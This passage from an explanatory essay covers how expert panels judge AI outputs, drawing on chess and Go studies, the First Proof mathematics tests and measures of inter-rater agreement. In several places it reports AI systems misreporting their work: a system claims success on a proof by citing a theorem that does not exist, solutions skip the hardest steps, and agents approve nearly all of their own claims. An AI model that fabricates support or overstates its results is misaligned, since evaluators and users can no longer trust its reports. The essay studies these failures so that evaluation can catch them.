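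Explanation didn't always help. In a later puzzle, a grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's pawn advance, a good move, because Black could reply with a rook move to try to keep extra material. AlphaZero's analysis had already included that reply, rated the rook as badly placed, and continued pushing the pawn. Schut and colleagues also noticed that in the final round the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose a worse one.

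A more basic limit is that AlphaZero's choice was always the correct answer. The grandmasters never saw a mistaken plan backed by equally detailed calculations, so the study does not show whether they would have praised bad ideas too.

### After years of practice with strong programs

Experts might get better at judging stronger machines with time. Elite chess players have had programs at least as strong as themselves since about the late 1990s, and can use them to check any move within seconds. To measure how this has affected players, researchers treat a strong program's evaluations as correct. The program scores each position in hundredths of a pawn, and a move's error is the difference between the score after the program's best move and the score after the move played.

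In *Computers and chess masters*, Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) examined more than 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found that the quality of play rose fairly steadily over four decades. Only the youngest top players improved markedly in the late 1990s, when powerful home computers and the internet arrived. The neural-network programs that followed AlphaZero made no significant difference to the best players. The world champion Magnus Carlsen said in 2019 that AlphaZero's influence had made him "a very different player in terms of style". He may well have been right, since an expert can absorb a machine's habits, and feel transformed by them, without choosing better moves on average. However, the study measured how well people played, and someone could become a better judge of moves without becoming a better player.

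People and programs also tend to seek out different positions. *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (Regan, Biswas and Zhou, 2014) compared human and computer games in a collection of over 3.5 million moves. Humans steered towards positions where one move is clearly best and the others lose quickly. They did so even in "freestyle" events, where they could consult programs but made the final choice themselves. Programs playing alone kept more options open. Regan and colleagues didn't test how well anyone ranks quiet moves, but players who find such moves hard to compare would have good reason to prefer positions they can settle by calculation.

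### When superhuman programs lose to bad play

The strongest Go programs had a weakness that people could understand and exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents solely to beat KataGo, a leading Go program. These opponents won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They won by leading it into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The same approach worked against other superhuman programs without further training. Human experts learned to use it without computer help, and consistently beat programs that would easily defeat them in a normal game.

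It took a specially trained program to find the weakness, but once it was known, human players could understand and use it. They could also check for themselves that it worked by playing a game to the end.

This result also complicates using strong programs as answer keys. If several programs share a blind spot, they may all give a bad move a good score, and their agreement is then no better evidence than the agreement of the authorities who had repeated Kling and Horwitz's verdict. Tablebases avoid the problem because they contain no estimates.

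The weakness was hard to repair. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training the programs on hand-made examples of the dangerous positions, training them through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and changing the design of the neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but as of June 2024 none stopped newly trained attackers, and most of the attacks that reliably worked were new versions of the old one. A system can therefore be far better than any human in ordinary play and still make mistakes that a human can be taught to provoke.

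### Refutations and quiet moves

Strong players seem able to judge a stronger machine's play when someone shows them a *refutation*, a specific reply that defeats the move. They can try each defence and see it fail. Analysts could check the draw that Kasparov missed this way, and Go experts could check the attack on KataGo. Quiet moves are much harder to judge, because their value may appear only dozens of moves later and several alternatives often look about as good. Grandmasters who had just studied AlphaZero's ideas still ranked its moves too low.

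This contrast would be better supported if one experiment had tested both halves. The evidence comes from different players doing different tasks, and none of these studies measured a detection rate or a false rejection rate. Tablebases would make such an experiment fairly easy to run, because they show for certain which moves win and which give up the win.

Other fields have refutations too. A counterexample disproves a mathematical conjecture, an input that crashes a program reveals a bug, and a dangerous drug interaction can rule out a treatment plan. But a research agenda or a long-term treatment plan is more like a quiet move, because its merit depends on how it compares with other sensible options over a long period. The chess evidence gives no reason to trust an expert's ranking of such plans.

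Experts' refutations are also less certain outside chess and Go. The grandmaster who rejected AlphaZero's pawn advance had a specific, reasonable objection, and only a stronger program's analysis showed that the objection was wrong. A physician who raises a similar objection to an AI system's treatment plan may have no stronger expert or program to consult. An evaluator should therefore ask experts for specific flaws and have someone test each one, such as by running the code or looking up the drug interaction, before counting it against the system. Finding no flaws is only modest evidence that the work is sound, because experts can miss things, as Kasparov did when he examined a chess position.

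## Setting up an expert panel, with research mathematics as the example

Journal referees read specialised work and identify its flaws, so an evaluator can build a panel by copying their procedure. Since February 2026, a group of research mathematicians has done this in a series of tests called First Proof. Each round, or batch, gives AI systems ten problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. The organisers changed the procedure after each batch, and their reasons help explain the purpose of each choice in panel design.

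For the first batch, eleven mathematicians posted questions from their own research, kept their solutions encrypted, and let anyone try the questions with AI for about a week. They set no formal grading scheme, as Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues explain in *First Proof* (2026). A question could have several valid proofs or counterexamples, so a human expert had to read each answer rather than just compare it with the author's solution.

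According to Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*, AI systems together solved at least six of the ten problems, but some of the solutions were nearly impossible to vet. OpenAI withdrew its initial confidence in its answer to problem 2. It was also hard to tell whose work the experts were judging. OpenAI's *first proof submissions* acknowledges that for some problems, people chose which of a few attempts to present. A referee's verdict on an attempt chosen this way is weak evidence of how often the system is right.

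The organisers therefore ran every system themselves in the second batch. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of them, told Scientific American (*As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*) that otherwise it wouldn't be clear what they were testing. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to answer them without human help. An evaluator in any field should decide who will run the systems, and under what conditions, before recruiting experts.

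### Choosing experts close to the work

The second batch took place in June 2026 and is the best documented. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026, *First Proof Second Batch*) asked the author of each problem to suggest referees and, after several rounds of invitations, found three per problem, or 30 in all. Four AI systems produced 39 solutions to the ten problems, as one system returned no answer to one problem. Two or three referees read each solution, depending on how intricate the editors thought it looked.

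Some of the errors needed a specialist to catch them, although good mathematicians from other fields would have been easier to find and less likely to share a speciality's assumptions. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed a complete proof for a problem about an equation driven by random noise. At the key point, it treated a result as true everywhere, but the theorem it cited proves the result only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions. The editors noted that a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate. In a problem set by the geometer Larry Guth, the same system cited a theorem from one of Guth's earlier papers that would have settled the question immediately. All three referees noticed that the paper contains no such theorem. A generalist could also have checked the paper, but would have had less reason to suspect the citation.

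The drawback of choosing specialists is that they may know each other and the problem's author, and may have read the same few papers. On the second problem, a referee complained that an AI solution cited other people's papers but not his own. The missing paper was by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem, so he seems to have been one of its referees. A problem's author knows better than anyone where a proof is likely to go wrong, but may also judge every answer against his own and care more than others about credit. A reasonable compromise is to pair someone that close to the problem with a referee from a neighbouring speciality.

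Money can also compromise a panel. First Proof gives its referees modest research funding, and part of its budget comes from unrestricted donations by companies whose systems it considered testing. It doesn't use those donations to pay its editors, and the problem authors promised not to work for AI companies from March to September 2026. This is a better arrangement than for the unit distance proof, where OpenAI asked the outside mathematicians to assess its own result.

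Before the tests, each author also had to write down how new the argument was, how it worked and how hard the problem had been. This protects the panel against hindsight, because an expert who has just read a solution can easily believe the problem was never difficult. Sam Payne and Jidong Wang, for instance, gave an advanced AI system a 60–70% chance of finding the right map in their geometry problem, but only a 40–50% chance of clearly verifying that the map worked. None of the four systems passed. The referees found that ChatGPT's answer had one vague paragraph in place of the most important step.

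### Hiding which system wrote the answer

The editors gave each system's solutions a random animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, and only they knew which system was which. A referee who knows that an answer came from a famous laboratory may read it more generously or look harder for errors. Hiding the name removes both biases and takes almost no effort.

Blinding doesn't hide everything. The referees knew that a machine had written every solution, and some solutions resembled each other. The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had entered a *harness*, a program that calls an AI model many times to draft and check its work. The harness used an OpenAI model that the company had also entered without a harness, and the two entries gave similar answers to the first problem. One referee reused part of the review of one answer when reviewing the other.

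A stricter design would mix unlabelled human proofs in with the machine ones. First Proof already had a human solution to every problem, so this would have meant reading one more proof per problem. Referees could not then have been more lenient or more strict with machine proofs as a group, and the editors would have learned how the same referees judge correct human proofs. But the referees would have had to work without the author's solution, which First Proof's referees often compared with the AI answers. They might also have recognized the machine proofs by their style. One referee singled out the phrase "it structurally mandates" in a solution as especially unnatural. An editor could rewrite every proof in one style, but might repair or break an argument in the process.

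Showing referees the author's solution helps them see where the difficulty lies, but it could also bias them against other approaches. There is some evidence that this didn't happen here. The best answer to the random-noise problem used a different method from the authors' and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result, and all three referees rated it essentially flawless.

### Fixing the verdicts

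Referees in the second batch chose among four verdicts:

- **Essentially flawless:** any disagreement is about style.
- **Minor revisions:** there are a few errors that someone can readily correct.
- **Major revisions:** the strategy may work, but fixing a flaw in how the solution carries it out would take significant work.
- **Reject:** the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

The first two counted as a pass, so the line between minor and major revisions mattered most. That line was vague, and some referees asked where it lay. When a solution contained a mathematical error or gap, the editors told referees to imagine that a mathematician with the right background had fixed it. If the referee would be confident enough in the fix not to need to review it, the verdict was minor revisions. Otherwise, it was major revisions.

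Asking referees whether they would need to see a corrected version works better than asking how serious an error is, because every referee has some experience of sending a paper back and deciding whether to look at it again. One referee judged that an expert would need between two days and a week to repair ProofCouncil's answer to the tenth problem, which is clearly a major revision. The test still depends on the referee's confidence, so in a borderline case an evaluator could have someone write the fix and check whether it works.

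The editors also ruled that a comprehensible and correct solution could not score below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. ProofCouncil's answer to Schwartz's problem followed his published paper line by line in places, including its labels, without citing it. The editors thought a journal would probably have rejected a human author at once for this, but the mathematics was right, so the solution passed. The results below are therefore about correctness, and a pass doesn't mean a journal would have published the work.

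| System, second batch | Solutions | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 9 | 6 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 10 | 5 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 10 | 5 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 10 | 1 |

On seven of the ten problems, at least one system passed. On two others, the best verdict was major revisions. No system made substantial progress on the remaining problem, Guth's. Momus's team reported that timeouts or similar faults had corrupted at least four of the system's calls, so Momus's score probably understates its ability.

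The referees repeatedly found that AI solutions explained the routine parts of an argument in great detail and glossed over the hardest steps. One solution even explained why (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1. Sometimes a solution said that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", or cited a paper that didn't contain it. A referee who checks only a few easy steps will therefore think too well of the solution. It would be better to ask each referee to find the hardest step and check it first.

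A panel can also use a finer scale. *ProofLoom* (2026), which evaluates AI systems that translate optimisation research into the language of the proof checker Lean, uses a seven-point scale with caps. A translation that reaches the wrong conclusion can't score above 3, and one that assumes a central step can't score above 5, however good the rest is. Without caps, a referee might give a high score to a translation that is mostly well written but lacks an essential idea. A finer scale records more detail, but seven points give referees six boundaries to agree on, and First Proof's referees had trouble with one of their three.

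### Why a wrong proof can score below zero

The four verdicts did not separate answers that admitted failure from answers that falsely claimed success. On Guth's problem, ProofCouncil made some real progress and stated clearly that it hadn't proved the main result, while ChatGPT invented a theorem and claimed to have succeeded. The editors rejected both, although a mathematician could use ProofCouncil's partial progress and would at least lose time by trusting ChatGPT's answer.

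For the third batch, in October 2026, the organisers introduced negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a system that declined to answer got 0. Suppose for simplicity that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and that a system has a probability p of being right. If it answers, its expected score is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1,

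which is above zero only if p is more than one half. If wrong answers scored zero instead, the expected score would be p, and the system should always answer, even when it is almost certainly wrong. An evaluator can choose the penalty to suit the stakes. With a penalty of L for a wrong answer, answering pays only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). A penalty of 9 means that the system should stay silent unless it is at least 90% sure.

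The organisers counted a solution as correct if its average referee score was 0.5 or better. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, give the results by system:

| System, third batch | Correct, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 7 |
| MerLean | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | 3 |
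| Humanize | 0 |

Siege, a harness for Claude Opus 5.5, declined five problems and got three of the other five right. It finished behind MerLean on the headline count because a refusal and a wrong proof count the same there. Developers who care mainly about that count still have a reason to submit a proof for every problem. If evaluators want systems to admit when they can't solve a problem, they have to make the total with penalties the main basis for comparison, or at least report it beside the headline count.

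Humanize was the only entrant built on an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. According to First Proof's announcement (2026), its solutions all contained major errors and cost about $2,000 in total. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. GPT-6 Astra solved the one problem that ProofCouncil missed, with an average score of 0.67, even though ProofCouncil uses Astra as one of its base models.

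An average like 0.67 is harder to interpret than a verdict. It could mean that two referees were fully satisfied and a third found a real gap, or that all three had mild doubts. In the first case, someone needs to look at the gap. The evaluator should therefore keep each referee's score and reasons, whatever number the table reports.

First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) also scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. This avoided a problem in the second batch, where referees had to pass a correct proof that they considered close to plagiarism. The separate scores differed a good deal. Nine of ProofCouncil's ten responses were correct, but a third of its responses had negative average scores for exposition. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's.

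ProofCouncil's rise from 6 in the first table to 9 in the second doesn't show how much it improved. The problems were different, their known proofs could be up to 12 pages long instead of 8, and an average score had replaced the editors' verdict. The systems had changed too, and ProofCouncil surely improved, since it was using much newer models. But with ten problems in each batch, two or three that happened to suit a system would be enough to produce a difference of this size.

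### Keeping the judges independent

A second opinion is most useful when the second judge hasn't heard the first one. The organisers brought the referees of the second batch together at Harvard for two days and told them to make up their own minds. The referees could ask each other mathematical questions, but only for clarification.

When referees meet in one place, one who is stuck on an unfamiliar definition can ask the person who invented it, and the editors can answer everyone's questions about the verdicts consistently. But it is hard to limit discussion to such questions. The referees debated at least one solution together and spent a lot of time working out how its gap might be filled. Although that was good mathematics, it meant their opinions of that solution were no longer independent evidence. The same people also judged several systems' answers to a problem, so a referee who misunderstood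 the problem could misjudge all of them.

To get both benefits, an evaluator can have each referee write a verdict alone, discuss the work with the other referees, and then write a second verdict. The first verdicts show how far the experts agree without help, and the second are probably more accurate. The evaluator should keep both sets and note who changed their mind and why.

The judge should also be independent of whoever did the work. In Jiang and colleagues' system, AI agents build a long proof from many small claims. When the agents reviewed their own claims, they rejected 3 out of 831. A separate reviewing agent then checked 206 of the accepted claims and rejected 20. The researchers had chosen many of the 206 deliberately, so that proportion doesn't apply to the whole set, and the separate reviewer was also an AI and could have been wrong. But both reviews used the same instructions,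 so the instructions alone don't explain why the agents rejected so few of their own claims.

In *ProofLoom*, one human expert and one AI model independently rate each item, and only the items on which they differ go to adjudication. This saves a great deal of expert time if the two usually agree. However, it can miss errors that mislead both of them, because items with matching ratings are not reviewed again.

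### Settling disputes

When referees disagree, an evaluator can take the majority verdict, average the scores, take the harshest verdict, or let an editor decide. A majority vote is simple and hard to manipulate, but it is a bad rule for proofs, because one referee who has found a fatal error should outweigh two who missed it. Taking the harshest verdict avoids this problem, but it gives every referee a veto, including one who has misunderstood the proof.

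In First Proof's second batch, the editors read the referees' reports and issued a single verdict on each solution. Jiang and colleagues tabulate the referees' individual recommendations, which show that the verdict could differ from a majority vote. Two of the three referees on ProofCouncil's answer to Payne and Wang's problem recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it. The solution relied on a "fact" supposedly in the literature. The referees thought it was probably true, but nobody had proved it, and a proof would take substantial work.

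The seventh problem asked whether a certain space can always be shrunk to a point, and all four systems correctly found a counterexample. ChatGPT's and Momus's solutions received the same three recommendations: one of "essentially flawless", one of minor revisions for citations, and one of minor revisions for the mathematics. Both solutions passed, but the editors rated ChatGPT's essentially flawless and Momus's as needing minor revisions, so the verdicts couldn't have been predicted from the recommendations alone. The editors may have been right, since they had also read the comments, and Momus had used notation that most mathematicians would consider incorrect.

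Editors had limited influence over which solutions passed, because the referees disagreed on pass or fail for only one of the 39. In a field where experts disagree more, the editor would decide many of the results, so the evaluator would need to choose the editor as carefully as the panel. The editor should at least write down the reason for each decision that goes against the majority.

### Publishing the reports

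First Proof published the problems, the human and AI solutions, the referees' reports, the editors' reasoning, and the systems' code and logs, so outsiders can check its work. For example, the October announcement says that ProofCouncil solved two more problems than in the previous batch, but the published verdicts show an increase of three, from 6 to 9. The organisers may have credited it with a seventh problem in the earlier batch, which it had failed to answer because of a technical fault but which they thought it would plausibly have passed.

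Once the solutions are online, nobody can reuse the problems, because the next generation of models may have trained on them. The organisers then have to find ten more mathematicians with unpublished results. FrontierMath, a set of several hundred hard problems with answers that a computer can grade, has kept nearly all of them private. Private problems can be used for longer, but the public has to take the results on trust. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to some of its problems and solutions, as Abouzaid and colleagues pointed out in February.

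Publication can also reveal who reviewed or submitted the work. Referees may write more frankly if they are anonymous, but in a small field the content of a review can identify its author, as Schwartz's evidently did. To protect those who submit work, *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) includes both human and AI evaluations of each entry but puts the entries for each problem in random order, so that nobody can match them with the public list of submissions.

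### What it costs

Thirty referees working two eight-hour days spend 480 hours in total, which is about 12 hours for each of the 39 solutions in the second batch, or a little under five hours for each of the 101 recommendations they made. This excludes the editors' time, the work of the referees who had checked the human solutions beforehand, and the months spent finding the problems. For the third batch, 30 reviewers again met for two days and had at most 45 solutions to read, or nearly 11 hours for each. By comparison, GPT-6 Astra produced all ten of its solutions for $36.

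An evaluator can save some of this time by reading in stages. In the second batch, 17 solutions received a recommendation to reject from every referee. If one referee had read each of these first and identified a fatal flaw, and a second had only confirmed it, the panel would have needed about a quarter fewer full reports. Staged reading saves less time as systems improve, because more solutions survive the first reading and need the full panel. Checking therefore takes more referee time while answers become cheaper to produce and more numerous. At 12 hours per solution, one person would need more than two years of full-time work to referee solutions to the 372 problems in OpenAI's October batch.

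Conferences are already under this strain. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received 1,665 submissions for its 2027 edition, up from about 800 before. Its programme committee limits each author to five submissions and requires a video in which an author explains the work (*STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*). The limit is a crude way to protect referees' time. It will sometimes keep out good papers, and a large group can get round it by listing different members as authors on different papers.

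The video moves part of the work back to the author, who has to understand the proof well enough to present it. Having to explain the hardest step on camera gives the author a reason to read that step beforehand. The video is weak evidence that the proof is right, since people can explain a false argument fluently.

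## Measuring how far experts agree

First Proof had several referees read each solution, so it could measure how often they reached the same verdict. Evaluators can measure this *inter-rater agreement* even without a reliable answer key. But there are several ways to calculate it, and the choice of method can make the same panel look excellent or almost useless.

### Correcting for chance

The simplest measure is *percent agreement*, the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. But it can be high by luck alone. If two people each approve nine answers in ten without reading any of them, they will both approve 81% and both reject 1%, and so agree 82% of the time.

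*Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that luck would produce:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If one judge approves a share a of the items and the other a share b, then

p_e = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b).

The two people who read nothing get a kappa of 0, and judges who always agree get 1.

*Gwet's AC1*, named after the statistician Kilem Gwet, estimates luck differently:

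AC1 = (p_o − p_g) / (1 − p_g), where p_g = 2π(1 − π)

and π is the average share of items that the two judges approve. Gwet assumes that judges guess only on hard items, and that two judges agree half the time when guessing is involved. Nobody can observe how often they guess, so he estimates it from the mix of verdicts as 4π(1 − π). That is 1 when the verdicts split evenly and 0 when they are all the same. Half of it is p_g.

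These formulas are for two judges and two verdicts. *Krippendorff's alpha* can handle any number of judges, and it still works if some of them skip some items:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha can also treat a one-step difference on a scale as less serious than a three-step one. It would suit First Proof's second batch, where the number of referees varied and the verdicts were on a scale from best to worst.

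### A kappa of 0.12 and an AC1 of 0.81

A large study of scientific reviewing shows how much the choice matters. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) collected reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, written by the journals' human reviewers and by three AI models from late 2025. They split the reviews into 2,960 separate criticisms. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each criticism was correct and, if so, whether it was significant and well supported.

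On average, 60.0% of the points made by GPT-5.2 passed all three tests, compared with 48.2% for each paper's best human reviewer, although the human's points were more often correct. How much weight this deserves depends partly on whether other scientists would have given the same ratings. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist rated the same points independently. On correctness, the published figures imply these counts:

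| | Human-written points | AI-written points |
|---|---|---|
| Both experts said "correct" | 470 | 273 |
| The experts split | 87 | 42 |
| Both said "not correct" | 11 | 25 |
| Percent agreement | 84.7% | 87.6% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

On the scale of labels that Kim and colleagues use, a kappa of 0.12 is "slight" agreement and an AC1 of 0.81 is "almost perfect". Yet both describe the same 568 human-written points. The difference comes entirely from the estimate of luck. About 90.4% of the verdicts were "correct", so for kappa

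p_e = 0.904² + 0.096² ≈ 0.826, and kappa = (0.847 − 0.826) / (1 − 0.826) ≈ 0.12.

For AC1,

p_g = 2 × 0.904 × 0.096 ≈ 0.174, and AC1 = (0.847 − 0.174) / (1 − 0.174) ≈ 0.81.

The percent agreement, about 85%, is how often a second expert would repeat the first one's verdict.

Kappa is the right measure of whether experts pick out the same bad points, and here they barely did. Both experts rejected the same 11 points, compared with about 5 if each had chosen at random which points to reject. When one expert rejected a point, the other rejected it only 20% of the time. This kappa is rather uncertain because it depends mostly on the 98 points that at least one expert rejected.

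AC1 measures how repeatable the verdicts are as a whole. It assumes that judges rarely guess when one verdict is much more common than the other. Kim and colleagues made it their main chance-corrected measure because kappa is known to fall sharply in such cases. But AC1 doesn't distinguish careful approval from lazy approval. Two people who each approved 90.4% of the points without reading them would get an AC1 of 0.79, almost as high as the scientists' 0.81. An evaluator relying on experts to catch rare errors should therefore look at kappa or the counts.

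The experts agreed much more about errors in the AI-written points than in the human-written ones. When one expert rejected an AI-written point, the other did too 54% of the time. Percent agreement and AC1 barely show this difference. One possible reason for it is that the AI reviewers had to state each claim and quote their evidence, which gave the experts something definite to check, while the human reviewers did not have to do this.

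### Whether it worked and why it failed

Evaluators often ask experts to pass or fail an answer and explain what went wrong, and developers use the explanations to decide what to fix. A check on the graders of *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), a set of 77 research-level mathematics problems, suggests that the explanations are less dependable than the verdicts. The mathematician who wrote a problem grades each AI proof from 0 (no progress) to 3 (a complete solution) and marks whether it has particular faults and merits. For the check, several people independently graded answers to 43 of the problems, which gave 144 pairs of judgements.

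| Judgement | Graders agreed |
|---|---|
| The final result is correct | 93.7% |
| The answer cites invented facts | 74.4% |
| The answer shows mathematical insight | 68.9% |
| The answer contains faulty logic | 66.7% |
| Overall progress, exactly the same score | 56.2% |
| Overall progress, within one point | 89.6% |

Schmitt and colleagues describe agreement on overall progress as high, at about 90%, but they count scores within one point of each other as agreement. Two people who each picked one of the four scores at random would agree by that measure 62.5% of the time. A single point can also matter a lot, because the step from 2 to 3 separates an incomplete proof from a complete one, and the benchmark's headline result is the share of complete solutions.

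None of these percentages is corrected for chance. If graders saw faulty logic in 30% of the answers, they would agree 58% of the time by chance, and the observed 66.7% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.2. Kappa for the final result would be above 0.8 even if three-quarters of the answers were right.

The graders had a sample solution, so checking a final result often meant little more than comparing two answers. But to diagnose faulty logic, they had to find the step that failed and decide whether it was an error or just an omission. They also had to distinguish faulty logic from a misunderstood concept, which had its own box on the form.

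Similarly, First Proof's referees almost always agreed on pass or fail but often described the flaws differently. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern among the journals' human reviewers. When one reviewer criticised part of a paper, another criticised the same part 43.8% of the time but made the same criticism only 25.8% of the time.

The scientists' ratings in that study fit this pattern less clearly. They agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a point was correct and 59.9% of the time on its significance, which they rated on a three-level scale. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was nearly the same for correctness (0.28) and significance (0.31). Experts probably agree most on whether something worked when they have a known result to compare it with.

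An evaluator should therefore trust a panel's count of successes more than its breakdown of errors. For example, *IMProofBench* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 made logical errors in 40% of its answers, but this figure depends on the judgement that graders agreed on least. With a superhuman system, there may be no known result to check answers against, and then graders can't make the judgement they agreed on most.

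### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice tested how much a panel's decisions depend on who sits on it. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that 166 papers completed the process. Both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on 43, so each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

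The conference had grown more than fivefold by 2021, and many researchers believed that its reviewing had become noisier. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment with 882 papers, without telling the committees, and found no sign of this. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%, and each again rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The 23.0% figure counts as agreement 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Excluding those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6%.

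If both committees had accepted the same share of papers but chosen them at random, they would have disagreed on 35.1% of papers. They actually disagreed on about 35% fewer than that, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.35.

The committees were much worse at picking out the best papers. One chose 29 to highlight and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. They still gave the same verdict on more than 94% of papers, because both left most papers off their lists. AC1 is about 0.94 and kappa is about 0.08. Anyone who saw only the AC1 would wrongly think the committees could identify outstanding work.

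On 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous. So if three experts all pass an answer, an evaluator can't assume that three others would too.

Reviewers also disagree when they rank papers rather than accept or reject them. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used the scores of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. When one reviewer's score put one paper above another, a different reviewer's scores ranked the two the same way 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The true agreement is probably somewhat higher, because the two papers usually had different reviewers, and some reviewers are harsher than others.

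Beygelzimer and colleagues call the 2014 experiment "a type of noise audit", a term from *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. In a noise audit, an organisation gives several of its professionals the same cases, stops them from conferring, and measures how much their judgements vary, which it can do without knowing the right answers.

Someone evaluating an AI system can do the same by sending a random tenth of its outputs to a second panel, without telling either panel which ones. The duplicate reviews added about 10% to the NeurIPS committee's workload. If a second panel is too expensive, the ordinary reviews may give a rough estimate of how often two panels would disagree. *The Review Lottery* (2026) simulated pairs of committees using reviews from another machine-learning conference, ICLR. With three reviewers on each committee, the simulated committees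 disagreed about as often as the real ones at NeurIPS in 2021.

It is also worth having each expert rescore a few items some weeks later, to see how much one person's scores vary. In Lin, Hirota and colleagues' *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026), experts rescored business proposals after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. Lin and colleagues don't say how many scores they compared, and the percentages are consistent with as few as eight, so this is only weak evidence of how unstable such judgements can be.

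### Carelessness, unclear criteria and different views

A noise audit measures how much experts disagree, but not why. After the 2021 decisions, the NeurIPS organisers showed senior committee members the other committee's reviews of the 203 papers on which the two committees had split, and received comments on 99 of them. In 48% of the responses, the committee member said that the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed.

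Carelessness is the easiest of these problems to deal with. A tired reviewer skips a step, or grades more harshly in the afternoon than in the morning, and would usually admit the slip if someone pointed it out. Shorter sessions and a second reader help, and having experts grade some items twice shows who is least consistent. But an expert who lacks a piece of knowledge can also look careless. Some of *IMProofBench*'s second graders marked a solution wrong because they didn't know that a result it cited existed. To prevent such errors, the evaluator needs graders whose expertise is closer to the problem, or a rule that graders look up every cited result.

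Experts may also notice the same things in an answer but judge them by different rules. Kim and colleagues held no training or calibration session, and they asked the scientists to mark a point "not correct" if it was unclear or if there was any slight doubt about it. Two scientists could agree that a point was true but badly worded and still give it different verdicts.

The remedy for unclear criteria is to have all the experts judge the same dozen or so practice items, compare their verdicts, and rewrite the instructions wherever they differ. Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) were similarly careful about criteria in *QEDBENCH*, where 48 experts graded AI proofs of university-level problems. Scores on the scale had fixed meanings, such as 0.25 for a fundamental logical failure and 0.9 for a lapse in exposition, and the experts refined the criteria for each problem. Two experts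 graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The instructions also required full credit for any complete proof, even if it took a different route from the reference solution.

Cortes and Lawrence suspect that some of the disagreement in 2014 arose because reviewers had to combine rigour, clarity, originality and significance into a single score and weighted them differently. They suggest asking for separate scores, as First Proof did in its third batch, and letting the committee decide how to combine them.

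Written criteria don't always help, though. When Lin and colleagues tried to make a small language model imitate experts' scores, adding each expert's stated criteria made the imitation worse for seven of the nine experts. The model may have been too weak to use the criteria, but Lin and colleagues also suspect that experts can't put everything they do into words, and that some of the criteria were rationalisations after the fact.

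Some disagreement remains after everyone has read carefully and understood the rules. One reviewer may value a bold idea with weak evidence, while another prefers a careful test of an old one. Cortes and Lawrence estimated how much this matters by modelling each score at NeurIPS 2014 as a sum of three parts:

score = the paper's quality + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's personal opinion of the paper

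Quality here means the part of the score that a paper's reviewers had in common. The variance was 1.28 for quality, 0.24 for reviewers' leniency and 1.27 for their personal views of the paper. An organiser can correct for leniency by adjusting the scores of reviewers who are harsh or generous with everything. About half of the remaining variance is shared and half is personal. The personal half must include some carelessness as well as real differences of view, because each reviewer scored a paper only once.

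When experts really disagree, the evaluator shouldn't push them towards consensus. Lin and colleagues argue that such disagreement can be legitimate. If two physicians accept the same facts about a treatment but one gives more weight to the patient's comfort and the other to survival, the evaluator should report both verdicts and the reasons for them. If the decision can't wait, someone with the authority to choose between the two values should do so openly.

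Evaluators can find out why two experts disagree by showing each the other's reasons. An expert who missed something will often say so, and one who read the instructions differently can explain how. If both still stand by their verdicts, their values may differ. But this test probably undercounts slips. Very few of the NeurIPS committee members conceded, and Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that opinions may be hard to change once formed.

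### Agreement without accuracy

Experts can agree perfectly and still be wrong. In an example from Cortes and Lawrence, two committees choose papers by counting the references, which would make their decisions consistent but worthless.

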